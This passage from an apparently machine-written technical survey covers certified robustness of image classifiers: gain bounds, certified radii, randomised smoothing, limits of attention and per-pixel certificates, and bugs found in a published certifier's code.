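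Each accuracy seems to come from one trained network, since the paper reports neither repeated runs nor error bars. With 10,000 test images, chance in the selection of images accounts for about half a point either way. Differences between training runs add to this and can easily be larger. This variation probably doesn't explain the 14-point lead on CIFAR-10, but it could explain the 2-point lead over a uniform limit of 2.0. The paper also lists 60,000 training, 10,000 test and 5,000 validation images for MNIST, which has only 70,000 in all, so the validation images must overlap with one of the other sets. If they overlap with the test set, the choice of settings was not independent of the test.

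No independent group seems to have attacked these networks since. The later letter by Aquino, Rahnama and their co-authors doesn't test them again either.

### The experiments of Aquino and colleagues

Aquino and colleagues trained a three-layer network on MNIST and an AlexNet on CIFAR-10, with layer limits from their own norm condition. They attacked both with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and PGD at strengths from 0.1 to 0.5. Their networks did better than an unregularised network and one with weight decay, especially against stronger attacks, but they report the accuracies only as curves. They chose the indices on MNIST, so the result there is somewhat favourable to their method. Using the same indices on CIFAR-10 was a fairer test.

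The strength of the attacks is hard to judge because the letter calls the same attack both FGSM and FGM. FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, up or down, and its strength is normally that amount, while the strength of FGM is usually the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. On MNIST, changing every pixel by 0.3 gives a perturbation of length 8.4, 28 times as long as one of length 0.3. With pixels between 0 and 1, a PGD attacker who may change each pixel by up to 0.5 could turn all images the same uniform grey, and no classifier could then do better than guessing.

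The indices for the whole network are δ = 0.4 and ν = −2, and Aquino and colleagues give the corresponding sector as approximately [−0.215, 0.465]. Their own formula instead gives slopes of (1 − √(1 + 3.2))/0.8 = −1.31 and (1 + √(1 + 3.2))/0.8 = 3.81. The printed slopes correspond to δ = 4 and ν = −0.4. The experiment can hardly have used those indices, because the first layer would then need a ν of at least −0.4, and no leaky ReLU layer with ν above −½ can meet the paper's norm condition.

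The letter doesn't list the layer indices or the norm limits, but its theorems narrow them down. If δ = 0.4 and ν = −2 for the network and the sign in the cascade theorem is corrected, |ν₁| can be at most 2, δ₁ must be at least |ν₂|, δ₂ at least |ν₃| and δ₃ at least 0.4. If all three layers of the MNIST network reduce the dimension, the largest product of norm limits they allow is about 0.31. The network's gain would then be less than a twelfth of the sector's upper slope of 3.81, so the sector describes the actual restriction very poorly. With the sign as printed, the method would yield no limits, because δ₁ could not exceed ν₂, but δ₁ is positive and ν₂ is negative.

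The experiment therefore shows that a set of norm limits helped. The letter doesn't compare its networks with any whose limits were chosen another way, so the experiment can't show that dissipativity is a good way to choose the limits.

### Norm limits without the theory

Farnia and colleagues provide separate evidence for norm limits, using one limit for all layers and no sector indices. They trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 against PGD attacks and compared several ways of reducing overfitting. On perturbed validation images, the network with spectral normalisation reached 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 55 per cent for weight decay and 48 per cent without regularisation. Batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer, reached 54 per cent, and dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reached 52. On test images under PGD, the limit also raised Inception's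 accuracy from 53 to 58 per cent and a ResNet's from 49 to 55 per cent. There was little to gain on MNIST, since most networks already reached 96 or 97 per cent.

An earlier method limits the norm of a convolution's filter, written out as a small matrix, instead of the norm of the whole convolution. With a nominal limit of 1.6, the two convolutional layers ended up with norms of 7.72 and 7.45. The network fitted its training images perfectly but reached only 55 per cent accuracy on perturbed validation images, 5 points less than with a correctly enforced limit. This supports the view that the size of the norms matters, not just the presence of an extra constraint during training.

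The Lyapunov analysis predicts more specifically that the norms of the first and last layers affect robustness most. The three AlexNets with products of about 22 come close to testing this. Their last-layer limits are 3.14, 2.81 and 1.80, their first-layer limits are nearly equal, and the middle layers make up the difference. If the last layer had a special influence, the third network should be clearly the most robust, but under PGD at 0.4 the three networks keep nearly equal accuracies of 52.0, 52.3 and 52.2 per cent.

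## What can be guaranteed about an attacked input, and how much is guaranteed today?

When an attack fails, a better one may still succeed, so the accuracies in the previous section are only upper limits on how robust those networks are. A certificate gives a distance from the image within which no perturbation can change the predicted class. This distance is margin/(√2 L), as given in the section on training.

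### From gain to a certified radius

Let z be the list of class scores and L an upper bound on the gain from image to scores. If class y is predicted, its lead over another class i is z_y − z_i. A perturbation d that changes the scores by Δz changes this lead by the inner product of Δz with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so the lead changes by at most

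√2‖Δz‖ ≤ √2 L‖d‖.

The worst case occurs when the score of y falls and the score of i rises by the same amount, L‖d‖/√2 each. The margin m is the smallest of the leads. Since no lead can fall by more than √2 L‖d‖, all of them stay positive as long as

‖d‖ < m/(√2 L).

With a margin of 1 and L = 1, the certified radius is 1/1.414 ≈ 0.71. In the worked example of Rahnama and colleagues, the digit classifier's norm limits multiply to 4.37. With L = 4.37, the certified radius is only 0.16 for the same margin.

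The result requires L to be a true upper bound, because an underestimate makes the radius too large. It applies to perturbations measured by Euclidean length. The margin must be positive, since a tie between two classes gives a radius of zero. The result assumes nothing about the attacker, who may know all the weights and have unlimited time.

Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A network that confidently classifies a seven as a one may have a large certified radius around that image. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies at the chosen radius.

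In use, the network may receive an image that an attacker has already altered. The certificate for that image covers every image within its certified radius, including the original if it is close enough. If the received image has a certified radius of at least 0.2 and the attacker moved it by less than 0.2, the original would have received the same label as the altered image. A perturbation of length ε lowers the margin by at most √2 Lε and the radius by at most ε, so the original needs a radius of 2ε to guarantee that the altered image still has a radius of ε.

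### Why a small output change is not enough

A limit on the output change can't certify a prediction without a margin between the class scores, because a tiny change can reverse the order of two scores that are almost equal. Aquino and colleagues acknowledge that their method "implicitly assumes there is some margin between classes" and that it cannot guarantee robustness for all attacks and datasets. Their letter reports no margins, so readers can't compute certified radii from its results.

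A large margin does not guarantee a large certified radius unless the network's gain is also limited. Brau and colleagues plot the margin around one CIFAR-10 photograph for two networks. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the gain of the scores must be at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07) ≈ 103. A network with a gain limit of 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24 for the same photograph, which requires a margin of only 0.34.

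The ordinary norm product could have provided certificates of this kind for the networks of Rahnama and colleagues, without sector theory. For a digit classifier with L = 4.37, certifying a radius of 0.3 requires a margin of √2 × 4.37 × 0.3 ≈ 1.85, which many digits may well have had. For an AlexNet whose limits multiply to 22, if pooling adds nothing to the gain, a radius of 0.1 requires a margin of 3.1 and a radius of 0.4 requires 12.4, which few photographs are likely to reach.

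Knowing the network's lower slope a as well as its upper slope b would not enlarge the certified radius. If a + b is positive, the sector [a, b] includes the map that multiplies every change by b. For this map, a perturbation d in the worst direction lowers the lead m by √2 b‖d‖. The certified radius is therefore m/(√2 b), which does not depend on a.

### The gap between proof and attack

A certified radius can be far below the true distance to the nearest misclassified image, because the bound on the gain may be loose and the network may amplify less around the image being certified than elsewhere. For one MNIST network, Fazlyab and colleagues certified barely one per cent of the digits at radius 1.58 with the norm product, and 63.4 per cent with their tighter bound, LipLT, using the same weights and margins.

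Comparing certified accuracy with accuracy under attack on the same network shows how much remains unsettled. Fazlyab and colleagues report both for several networks:

| Dataset and radius | Network | Accuracy under PGD | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | Fazlyab and colleagues | 88.0% | 63.4% |
| MNIST, 1.58 | GloRo | 68.9% | 50.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | GloRo | 69.2% | 58.4% |
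| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | Ordinary training | 32.5% | 0.0% |

GloRo is an earlier training method that uses the norm product. The true robust accuracy of each network lies between the two columns. For about a quarter of the digits in the first row, the attack found no successful perturbation, but the bound did not rule one out.

### Global and local bounds

The bounds so far are global, meaning they hold for every pair of inputs. A local bound covers only the inputs within a distance R of a particular image. It can be much lower, because many ReLU neurons stay on or off throughout that region.

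The small network from the section on stacked layers, y = ReLU(u) − ReLU(u − 1), illustrates the difference between global and local gain. Suppose it predicts class A when y is above 0.5. At u = 3 the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the threshold. The global gain is 1, which certifies a radius of 0.5 (without the √2, since there is only one score). But the output is constant above u = 1, so the local gain within a distance of 2 is zero, and the prediction can't change within that distance. The true distance to the boundary is 2.5.

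A local bound holds only within its own region, so the certified radius is the smaller of R and the lead divided by the local gain. With R = 2.4, the region includes some inputs where the slope is 1, so the certified radius drops back to 0.5.

The gradient at the image is not a local bound. In the example it is zero at u = 3, which would suggest that no perturbation could change the prediction. For a differentiable function with one output and a convex domain, the gain is the largest gradient length anywhere in that domain (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*). A certificate therefore needs an upper bound on the gradient length throughout the region, which sampling a few points can't provide.

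A program computes a global bound once and can then certify each image with a single pass through the network, but it must recompute a local bound for every image. Fazlyab and colleagues list their reliance on global bounds as a limitation, but they doubt that local gain bounds are better than other local methods that need similar computation. Those methods include verifiers, which encode the network and the allowed perturbations as a system of constraints and search for a violation. For ReLU networks, deciding exactly whether a violation exists is NP-complete, so practical verifiers relax the constraints and sometimes return no answer.

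### Perturbations inside the network

The same argument applies to a change that enters between two layers, such as a hardware fault or an attacker's alteration of stored features. Only the layers after that point can amplify it. If those layers together have gain at most T, a change of length below m/(√2 T) can't alter the prediction.

For the digit classifier with norm limits 1.76, 2.46 and 1.01, the layers after the first have a gain of at most 2.46 × 1.01 = 2.48. With a margin of 1, the network tolerates any change of length up to 0.28 in the first layer's output and up to 0.70 in the second layer's output. If changes d₀, d₁ and d₂ enter at the input and after the first and second layers, their effects on the scores can add up, so the condition becomes

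4.37‖d₀‖ + 2.48‖d₁‖ + 1.01‖d₂‖ < 0.71.

A bound on the whole network does not cover a change that enters between layers. The earlier pair of ReLU layers, with weights diag(2, 0.5) and diag(0.5, 2), has an overall gain of 1, but its second layer alone has a gain of 2, so a change that enters between them can have twice the effect that the overall bound suggests.

The hidden radii also depend on the scale of the hidden values. Shifting a factor of 10 from the second layer to the first, as in the section on stacked layers, leaves the predictions unchanged but makes the radius after the first layer ten times as large. Such a radius is informative only when compared with the typical size of the values in that layer.

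### The best certified accuracies of 2025 and 2026

Most results use radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, or about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42, with pixel values between 0 and 1. These radii are small. A perturbation of length 36/255 spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image changes each by about two-thirds of one brightness step (1/255). The guarantee also covers perturbations that change only one number, which can then change by 36 steps.

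*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the highest certified accuracies in the table below, except at the largest radius without extra data. Its network has a gain limit of 1 because its matrices stay orthogonal throughout training and it shifts parts of the image by one pixel instead of applying convolutions. BRONet (2025) is LipNeXt's closest competitor, and AOL is the network of almost-orthogonal layers from 2022. The extra data are artificial images from a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise.

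| CIFAR-10 network | Parameters | Extra data | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | no | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| BRONet | 68 million | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68 million | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
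| LipNeXt | 256 million | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512 million | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The extra images raise certified accuracy more than the choice of architecture does. They add 6 points to the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt at the smallest radius and nearly 12 at the largest. With the same extra images, seven other ways of limiting the gain reach between 76.4 and 78.3 per cent at 36/255. Without the extra images, a larger LipNeXt is more accurate on clean images but has lower certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5 per cent of certified accuracy, so further improvements would take ever larger amounts of data.

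ImageNet is much harder. Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for radius 36/255 and radius 1, so the two certified accuracies in the LipNeXt row come from different networks.

| ImageNet network | Parameters | Extra data | Clean / certified, 36/255 | Clean / certified, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
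| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At radius 1, the largest LipNeXt is 8 points ahead of the earlier LiResNet. At 36/255, Hu and colleagues report a 3-point lead over prior work, but the model is only half a point ahead of BRONet with extra data and has more than twenty times as many parameters. Its clean accuracy is also low for ImageNet, where an ordinary ResNet-50 from 2015 reaches about 76 per cent.

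Larger networks still improve certified accuracy. On a subset of 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, Hu and colleagues kept the depth at 32 layers and doubled the width from 1,024 to 2,048 and again to 4,096. Certified accuracy rose from 22.9 to 26.2 and then to 30.0 per cent, although each doubling quadruples the number of parameters. Adding layers stopped helping earlier, with certified accuracy at 26.9 per cent for 64 layers and 26.8 per cent for 128.

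### Randomised smoothing

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October 2026) identifies two approaches as currently achieving the highest certified accuracy against Euclidean perturbations. The first builds a gain limit into the network. The second, randomised smoothing, adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common label.

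Smoothing is also a way to limit gain. Let p be the probability that a noisy copy receives a given label, and let Φ⁻¹ convert a probability into a number of standard deviations, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. If the noise has standard deviation σ, then Φ⁻¹(p) has a gain of at most 1/σ as a function of the image, whatever network does the classifying. The difference between two such values has a gain of at most 2/σ. Dividing the lead by this gain gives the certified radius

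(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where p_A and p_B belong to the two most common labels. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.64.

No one can compute these probabilities exactly for a large network, so the program estimates them by sampling. Hu and colleagues put the usual rate of false certificates below 0.1 per cent and the number of passes through the network at thousands to tens of thousands per image. Because each image needs so many passes, most evaluations use at most 1,000 test images. The sample size also limits the radius. If all 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label, one can conclude with 99.9 per cent confidence only that p_A is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to 3.8σ.

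Hu and colleagues compare the two approaches on computation and certainty but not on accuracy, where smoothing is well ahead on ImageNet. At radius 1, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reached a certified accuracy of 37 per cent, and *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) reached 54 per cent by using a diffusion model to remove the noise before classification. The largest LipNeXt reaches 22.4 per cent. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the 2022 result relied on large pre-trained networks, but a main advantage of smoothing is that it can use such networks without constraining their weights.

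Hu and colleagues consider any rate of false certificates unacceptable in security-critical uses. Whether a rate of 0.1 per cent matters in practice depends on the system's other error rates. The difference in computation is harder to dismiss, since a network with a built-in gain limit certifies each prediction in the same pass that produces it.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training gives the highest accuracies under attack, but they are not proven. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023), Zekai Wang, Pang and colleagues reported 84.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 under a strong set of attacks of length 128/255, or 0.50. The best LipNeXt certifies 55.8 per cent at the shorter length of 0.42, so accuracy under the attacks tried is at least 29 points higher than what a built-in gain limit can prove. The two figures come from different networks, so one can't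 tell how much of the gap is slack in the proof and how much is a real difference in robustness. A stronger attack could lower the 84.9 per cent, whereas the 55.8 per cent holds against every attack within its radius, apart from rounding errors.

Brau and colleagues give 74 per cent as the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, for a network trained on 300 million generated images. The attacker may change every colour value by up to 8/255. Together these changes can have a Euclidean length of up to 1.74, so the figure shouldn't be compared directly with accuracies certified for changes of length 0.14 or 0.42.

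For small perturbations, the accuracy that can be proven today is higher than the accuracy Rahnama and colleagues measured under attack in 2020. The best of their AlexNets, trained with both norm limits and adversarial training, kept 76.2 per cent accuracy under PGD at length 0.1. The largest LipNeXt has a proven accuracy of 81.7 per cent at 0.14. At greater lengths proven accuracy is still lower, at 55.8 per cent for a length of 0.42, while one of the AlexNets kept 64.3 per cent under PGD at 0.4. LipNeXt is a much larger network and had extra training images, so better bounds are not the only reason for the progress.

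### Why attention has no global gain bound

Transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, split their input into tokens, such as pieces of text or patches of an image, and represent each token as a list of numbers. A self-attention layer multiplies the tokens by learned matrices and replaces each token with a weighted average of the results. To find the weights, the layer scores each pair of tokens by taking their inner product, also after multiplying them by learned matrices. The softmax function then turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1.

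The problem already appears with three tokens, q, t and −t, each a single number, when all learned matrices equal 1. When q is zero, all its scores are zero, so the three weights are equal and the average is zero. If q rises slightly, its score with t rises by t times as much and its score with −t falls by the same amount. This shifts weight from −t to t, which moves the average by the weight shifted times 2t. Since the weight shifted is itself proportional to t, the output changes about 2t²/3 times as fast as q. For t = 10, raising q by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.67. For t = 100 the factor is about 6,700, and it has no upper limit because t has none.

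The unbounded gain comes from multiplying tokens by each other, which makes the attention layer's response to one token depend on the size of the others. The softmax does not cause it, because *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (Nair, 2025) proves that the softmax's gain is at most ½. Nair also perturbed the attention scores of three vision transformers with 86 to 632 million parameters and measured a softmax gain below ½ in every layer.

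Transformers usually limit the size of tokens with layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. But this step has no gain bound either. It turns a token with entries 1 + s and 1 − s into (1, −1) for any positive s and into (−1, 1) for any negative s, so an arbitrarily small change to the token can reverse the result. Implementations add a small constant to the variance, which makes the gain finite but very large.

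The tokens of a particular image have a known size, so a local bound is possible. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) proposes one for transformers. A global bound requires changing the attention layer itself. One early proposal replaces the inner product with the negative squared distance between tokens. In the example, a distant token then gets a weight of about e^(−t²), which shrinks faster than t² grows, and the output never changes much faster than q.

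The bound for this version gets worse with more tokens, because many distant tokens can together outweigh a nearby one. With 1,000 tokens at a distance of 2.6 from q, half on each side, the output changes nearly eight times as fast as q. LipsFormer (2023) instead scores tokens by the angle between them, replaces layer normalisation with a step that only subtracts the average, and scales down what each block adds to its input.

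More recent designs include LipShiFT, a vision transformer based on shifts, and transformers whose self-attention has a gain of at most 1, both cited in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026). But Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider the bounded versions more useful for stable training than for certification. The largest certified image classifiers avoid the problem by leaving out attention. LipNeXt has the general layout of a transformer but mixes information between patches only by shifting them, which preserves the length of every change.

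## Which attacks and errors do the bounds leave open?

A Euclidean certificate covers every perturbation up to a certain length, but many changes that a person would hardly notice are longer than that. An attacker who can change every number in a 32 by 32 colour image by up to 8/255 can produce a perturbation of length 1.74, about four times the largest radius in the previous section's CIFAR-10 comparison. A certificate for length 0.42 covers changing every number by up to 0.42/√3072, which is just under 2/255.

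### Small changes to every pixel

The per-pixel norm measures a perturbation by its largest change to any single input value. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) introduces BRONet, a network certified in the Euclidean norm, and tests it against per-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10. It compares BRONet with STAPS and SABR, two training methods for per-pixel certificates.

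| Network | Clean accuracy | Under attack, 2/255 | Under attack, 8/255 | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet | 81.6% | 68.8% | 21.0% | 42.5% for length 0.42 |
| STAPS | 79.8% | 65.9% | not reported | 62.7% for 2/255 per pixel |
| SABR | 52.0% | not reported | 35.7% | 35.3% for 8/255 per pixel |

At 2/255, BRONet withstands the attack at least as well as STAPS, but its certificates cover much less of that robustness. At 8/255, BRONet loses most of its accuracy under attack, and what remains is lower than SABR's certified accuracy, although SABR's clean accuracy is 30 points below BRONet's.

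A network can instead have a gain limit in the per-pixel norm. For a linear layer, the per-pixel gain is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its weight matrix. If the network's gain is at most L, a perturbation of size ε can lower one score by at most Lε and raise another by at most Lε, so the certified radius is margin/(2L). Luo and colleagues also define gains with different norms for input and output. A Euclidean limit controls the per-pixel gain only weakly. For example, a neuron with 3,072 equal weights of 1/√3072 has a Euclidean gain of 1 but a per-pixel gain of √3072, or about 55.

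A per-pixel limit greatly restricts what ordinary layers can do. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) studies networks in which every weight matrix has per-pixel gain at most 1 and every neuron has its own activation function of gain at most 1. For any non-constant logical function of d pixels that ignores their order, such as OR, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues construct data on which no such network has a certified radius above 1/(2d).

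To derive the limit for OR, let a black image belong to class A and the d images with one white pixel belong to class B. For any neuron in the first layer, the sizes of its responses to the d possible pixel changes add up to at most 1, because its absolute weights do. The same limit holds for neurons in later layers and for each class score, because each combines the outputs of the previous layer with absolute weights that also add up to at most 1. The sizes of the changes in A's lead over B therefore add up to at most 2, so at least one pixel changes this lead by at most 2/d. That change must reverse the lead, so the margin on one of the two images is at most 1/d, and its radius at most 1/(2d). With 784 pixels, this radius is about a sixth of one brightness step.

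A classifier can achieve a radius of ½ on these data by using the brightest pixel's value as one score and 1 minus that value as the other. The brightest pixel's value has per-pixel gain 1, and it is 0 for the black image and 1 for all the others, so the margin is 1 on every image. A gain limit of 1 therefore does not rule out the best possible radius, and the restriction comes from the layers.

### Sorting and distances instead of ReLU

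Zhang and colleagues show that networks escape this restriction if their neurons can compute a maximum. GroupSort layers do this by dividing their values into groups and sorting each group. The usual version, MaxMin, sorts pairs, so finding the maximum of many values takes several layers, each at most halving the number of candidates. The earlier work that Zhang and colleagues cite uses at most four layers. At that depth, a MaxMin network's error in computing the maximum of 784 pixels between 0 and 1 is at least 0.49 for some image, compared with a maximum error of 0.5 for a network that always outputs ½.

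A distance neuron computes the largest per-pixel difference between its input and a learned vector, then adds a constant. If every entry of that vector is −c, with c large enough, the difference is c plus the largest input, so setting the constant to −c makes the neuron output the largest input. Two layers of such neurons can represent any logical function of the pixels.

Zhang and colleagues introduce SortNet, which includes both designs as special cases. Each neuron sorts its inputs and takes a weighted sum, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. Sorting would slow training, so they choose weights that shrink by a constant factor from one rank to the next. The maximum of a random subset of the inputs then equals the weighted sum on average, so training can use that maximum instead of sorting.

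SortNet reached a certified accuracy of 93.4 per cent on MNIST at a per-pixel radius of 0.3, where GroupSort certified almost nothing useful. On CIFAR-10, SortNet reached 56.9 per cent at 2/255 and 40.4 per cent at 8/255. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) used generated training images to raise the 8/255 figure to 41.8 per cent. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still describes Lipschitz-based methods as the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At 2/255 they trail STAPS, which certifies 62.7 per cent.

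Ordinary networks can also use a local bound. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) uses local gains in the per-pixel norm and cites earlier work that caps each ReLU at a learned maximum. A neuron that stays above its cap throughout the region doesn't respond to the perturbation, which tightens the bound. Randomised smoothing is harder to use on large inputs because, according to results that Zhang and colleagues cite, its useful per-pixel radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of input values.

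### Patches, shifts and rotations

Turning one pixel of a colour image from black to white is a perturbation of length √3 ≈ 1.73, so a certificate for 0.42 doesn't cover even this. A sticker of 5 by 5 pixels that changes each colour value by 0.5 has length 4.3. With a gain limit of 1, a network would need a margin of 6.1 to guarantee its prediction against every such sticker, but the gain-limited network in the previous section's CIFAR-10 example had a margin of about 0.34. Using the per-pixel norm doesn't help, because the sticker's size in that norm is 0.5, or 128 brightness steps.

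Moving an image slightly can also produce a long perturbation. Suppose the left half of a 32 by 32 colour image is black and the right half white. Moving the picture one pixel to the right changes 32 pixels from white to black, which gives a perturbation of length √96 ≈ 9.8. A rotation by 5 degrees moves points near the edge of the image by about 1.3 pixels, so its effect can be similar. If the program interpolates between pixels, a certificate with radius 0.42 covers shifts of this picture by only about 0.04 pixels.

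A designer can build some of these invariances into the network. If every filter in the first layer is an edge detector like the one in the section on single layers, uniform brightening doesn't change the scores. Raising every value by 0.05 is a perturbation of length 2.8, but the certificate now covers it together with any further perturbation inside the radius, as long as no value leaves its permitted range. Convolutions that wrap around at the edges and move one pixel at a time, followed by an average over all positions, give the same scores after any whole-pixel shift that also wraps around. Rotations by a few degrees don't map the pixel grid onto itself, so no equally simple construction covers them.

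The certificate also works with distances other than norms, if one can bound each layer's gain with respect to them. Brau and colleagues describe a text classifier whose certificate counts edits (insertions, deletions and substitutions). For images, it is hard to find a distance that is small for harmless changes, large for changes of meaning, and simple enough for a layer-by-layer bound.

### Does robustness have to cost accuracy?

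Networks with certificates are usually less accurate on clean images. On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues' largest LipNeXt model is about 19 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50. This gap could mean that accuracy and robustness conflict, or that current methods are poor at achieving both.

Accuracy and robustness conflict on some data. Suppose each input is two numbers. The first is always 0.1 for class A and −0.1 for class B. The second is 1 for A and −1 for B, but has the wrong sign in 10 per cent of cases. A classifier can always be right by using the first number. But if its predictions must stay unchanged within a radius of 0.5, it has to ignore that number, because inputs that differ only there are 0.2 apart, and it can then be right at most 90 per cent of the time.

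If examples of different classes are always at least 2r apart, the conflict disappears for radii up to r. Let d_A and d_B be the distances from an input to the nearest example of each class. Moving the input changes each distance by at most the length of the move, so d_B − d_A changes by at most twice that length. This difference is at least 2r at an example of class A, so it stays positive within a distance r of that example. A classifier that compares the two distances therefore classifies every example correctly and has a gain of at most 2. Zhang and colleagues use the same nearest-neighbour construction to show that a radius of ½ is possible on their logical data.

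The argument therefore depends on how far apart real classes are. Two CIFAR-10 images with different labels and certified radii of 0.42 must be at least 0.84 apart. Images closer than that differ by less than 4 brightness steps in a typical pixel value, and the total distance between them is less than that from turning one pixel from black to white. Apart from labelling errors, such pairs should almost never show different things. On MNIST, a radius of 1.58 requires a distance of 3.16, which is about the distance from turning ten pixels from black to white. Changing ten pixels could plausibly turn some ones into sevens, so an unavoidable loss of accuracy is more credible there.

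This argument shows only that a suitable classifier exists. Comparing distances to the training images guarantees nothing about new images, and pixel distance is a poor indicator of what a photograph shows. Training also has to find, from limited data, a function that separates new images by a margin.

### The loss and the training data

A limit on gain doesn't by itself make networks less expressive as classifiers, because any network with finite gain can be rescaled to meet the limit without changing its predictions. For example, dividing all the scores of a network with gain 50 by 50 reduces its gain to 1. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) describes gain-limited networks as universal approximators for tasks other than regression.

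The loss, however, depends on the size of the scores. Training programs often divide the scores by a number called the temperature before computing cross-entropy. A gain limit of 1 with temperature 0.1 has the same effect on the loss as a gain limit of 10 with temperature 1. *LiST* (2026) proposes a training method that makes this link between temperature and gain explicit. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures raise certified accuracy at large radii but lower clean accuracy further.

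The MNIST comparison in the section on training fits this explanation. Raising the gain limit of sandwich layers from 1 to 4 added two points of clean accuracy. Scaling the last layer converts a network with one limit into a network with the other, so both kinds can represent the same class boundaries, and the improvement must come from training.

Training data also matter. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) says generated images help mainly because they are easier to classify on average, so training can focus on making the boundary robust. According to the paper, hard images improve ordinary accuracy but do little for robustness. Training on generated images alone made the results worse. BRONet's loss similarly puts less weight on images whose margin already comfortably exceeds the target, which leaves more of the network's capacity for the others.

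These results suggest that the loss of accuracy at small radii comes more from current training methods than from a fundamental limit. They don't show how to avoid the loss on photographs, where even the best gain-limited networks remain well behind in accuracy.

### What norm-limited ReLU layers lose

The architecture also limits what a bounded network can compute. A stack of ReLU layers with spectral norms of at most 1 can't compute the absolute value |x|, although that function has gain 1. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so every layer would have to preserve the full length of a change in the input. Any ReLU neuron that carries part of the change would then have to be on for almost every input, so the network could only compute a straight line.

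The nearest ReLU formula is |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which uses two weight matrices of norm √2. Reducing both norms to 1 gives |x|/2, which has the same shape, and a classifier based on it could have the same boundary. But the bound of 1 is twice the true gain, so the certified radius is half what it could be. ReLU's loss of expressive power can therefore shrink the certificates even when it doesn't reduce accuracy.

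MaxMin avoids the loss because sorting two numbers doesn't change the length of the pair. A first layer of norm 1 maps x to x/√2 and −x/√2. Sorting turns these into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and a last layer of norm 1 combines them into |x|. A skip connection also works, since the convex potential layer from an earlier section computes −|u| with plain ReLU.

Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks of gain 1 can approximate every function of gain 1 on a bounded region. Such results cover functions with a single output, and Brau and colleagues know of none for functions with several outputs, such as a classifier with many classes. They also note that the corresponding theorem for GroupSort concerns the per-pixel norm and doesn't transfer directly to the Euclidean norm.

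Preserving length is not enough in the per-pixel norm. The activation |x| preserves the size of every small change, but the argument about OR applies to it as much as to ReLU. Zhang and colleagues therefore attribute the failure of ordinary layers in this norm to the limit on the weights rather than to the activation function.

### When the program departs from the proof

A certificate is a theorem about exact numbers, but the program that computes it can contain mistakes. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three exploitable flaws in the published code of GloRo, a training method compared in the previous section.

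The most striking flaw was in the power iteration that estimates spectral norms. Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. The network's true gain barely changed, but the code rescaled intermediate vectors incorrectly and so reported a very small gain. The program then gave the network a certified accuracy of 98.42 per cent at radius 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the program had certified all 8,682.

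Another mistake let the program certify an input at any radius when all classes tied. An attacker who knows the weights can search for an input that makes every score zero and obtain a certificate for it. The third flaw was that rounding turned the computed gain of a network with tiny weights into zero.

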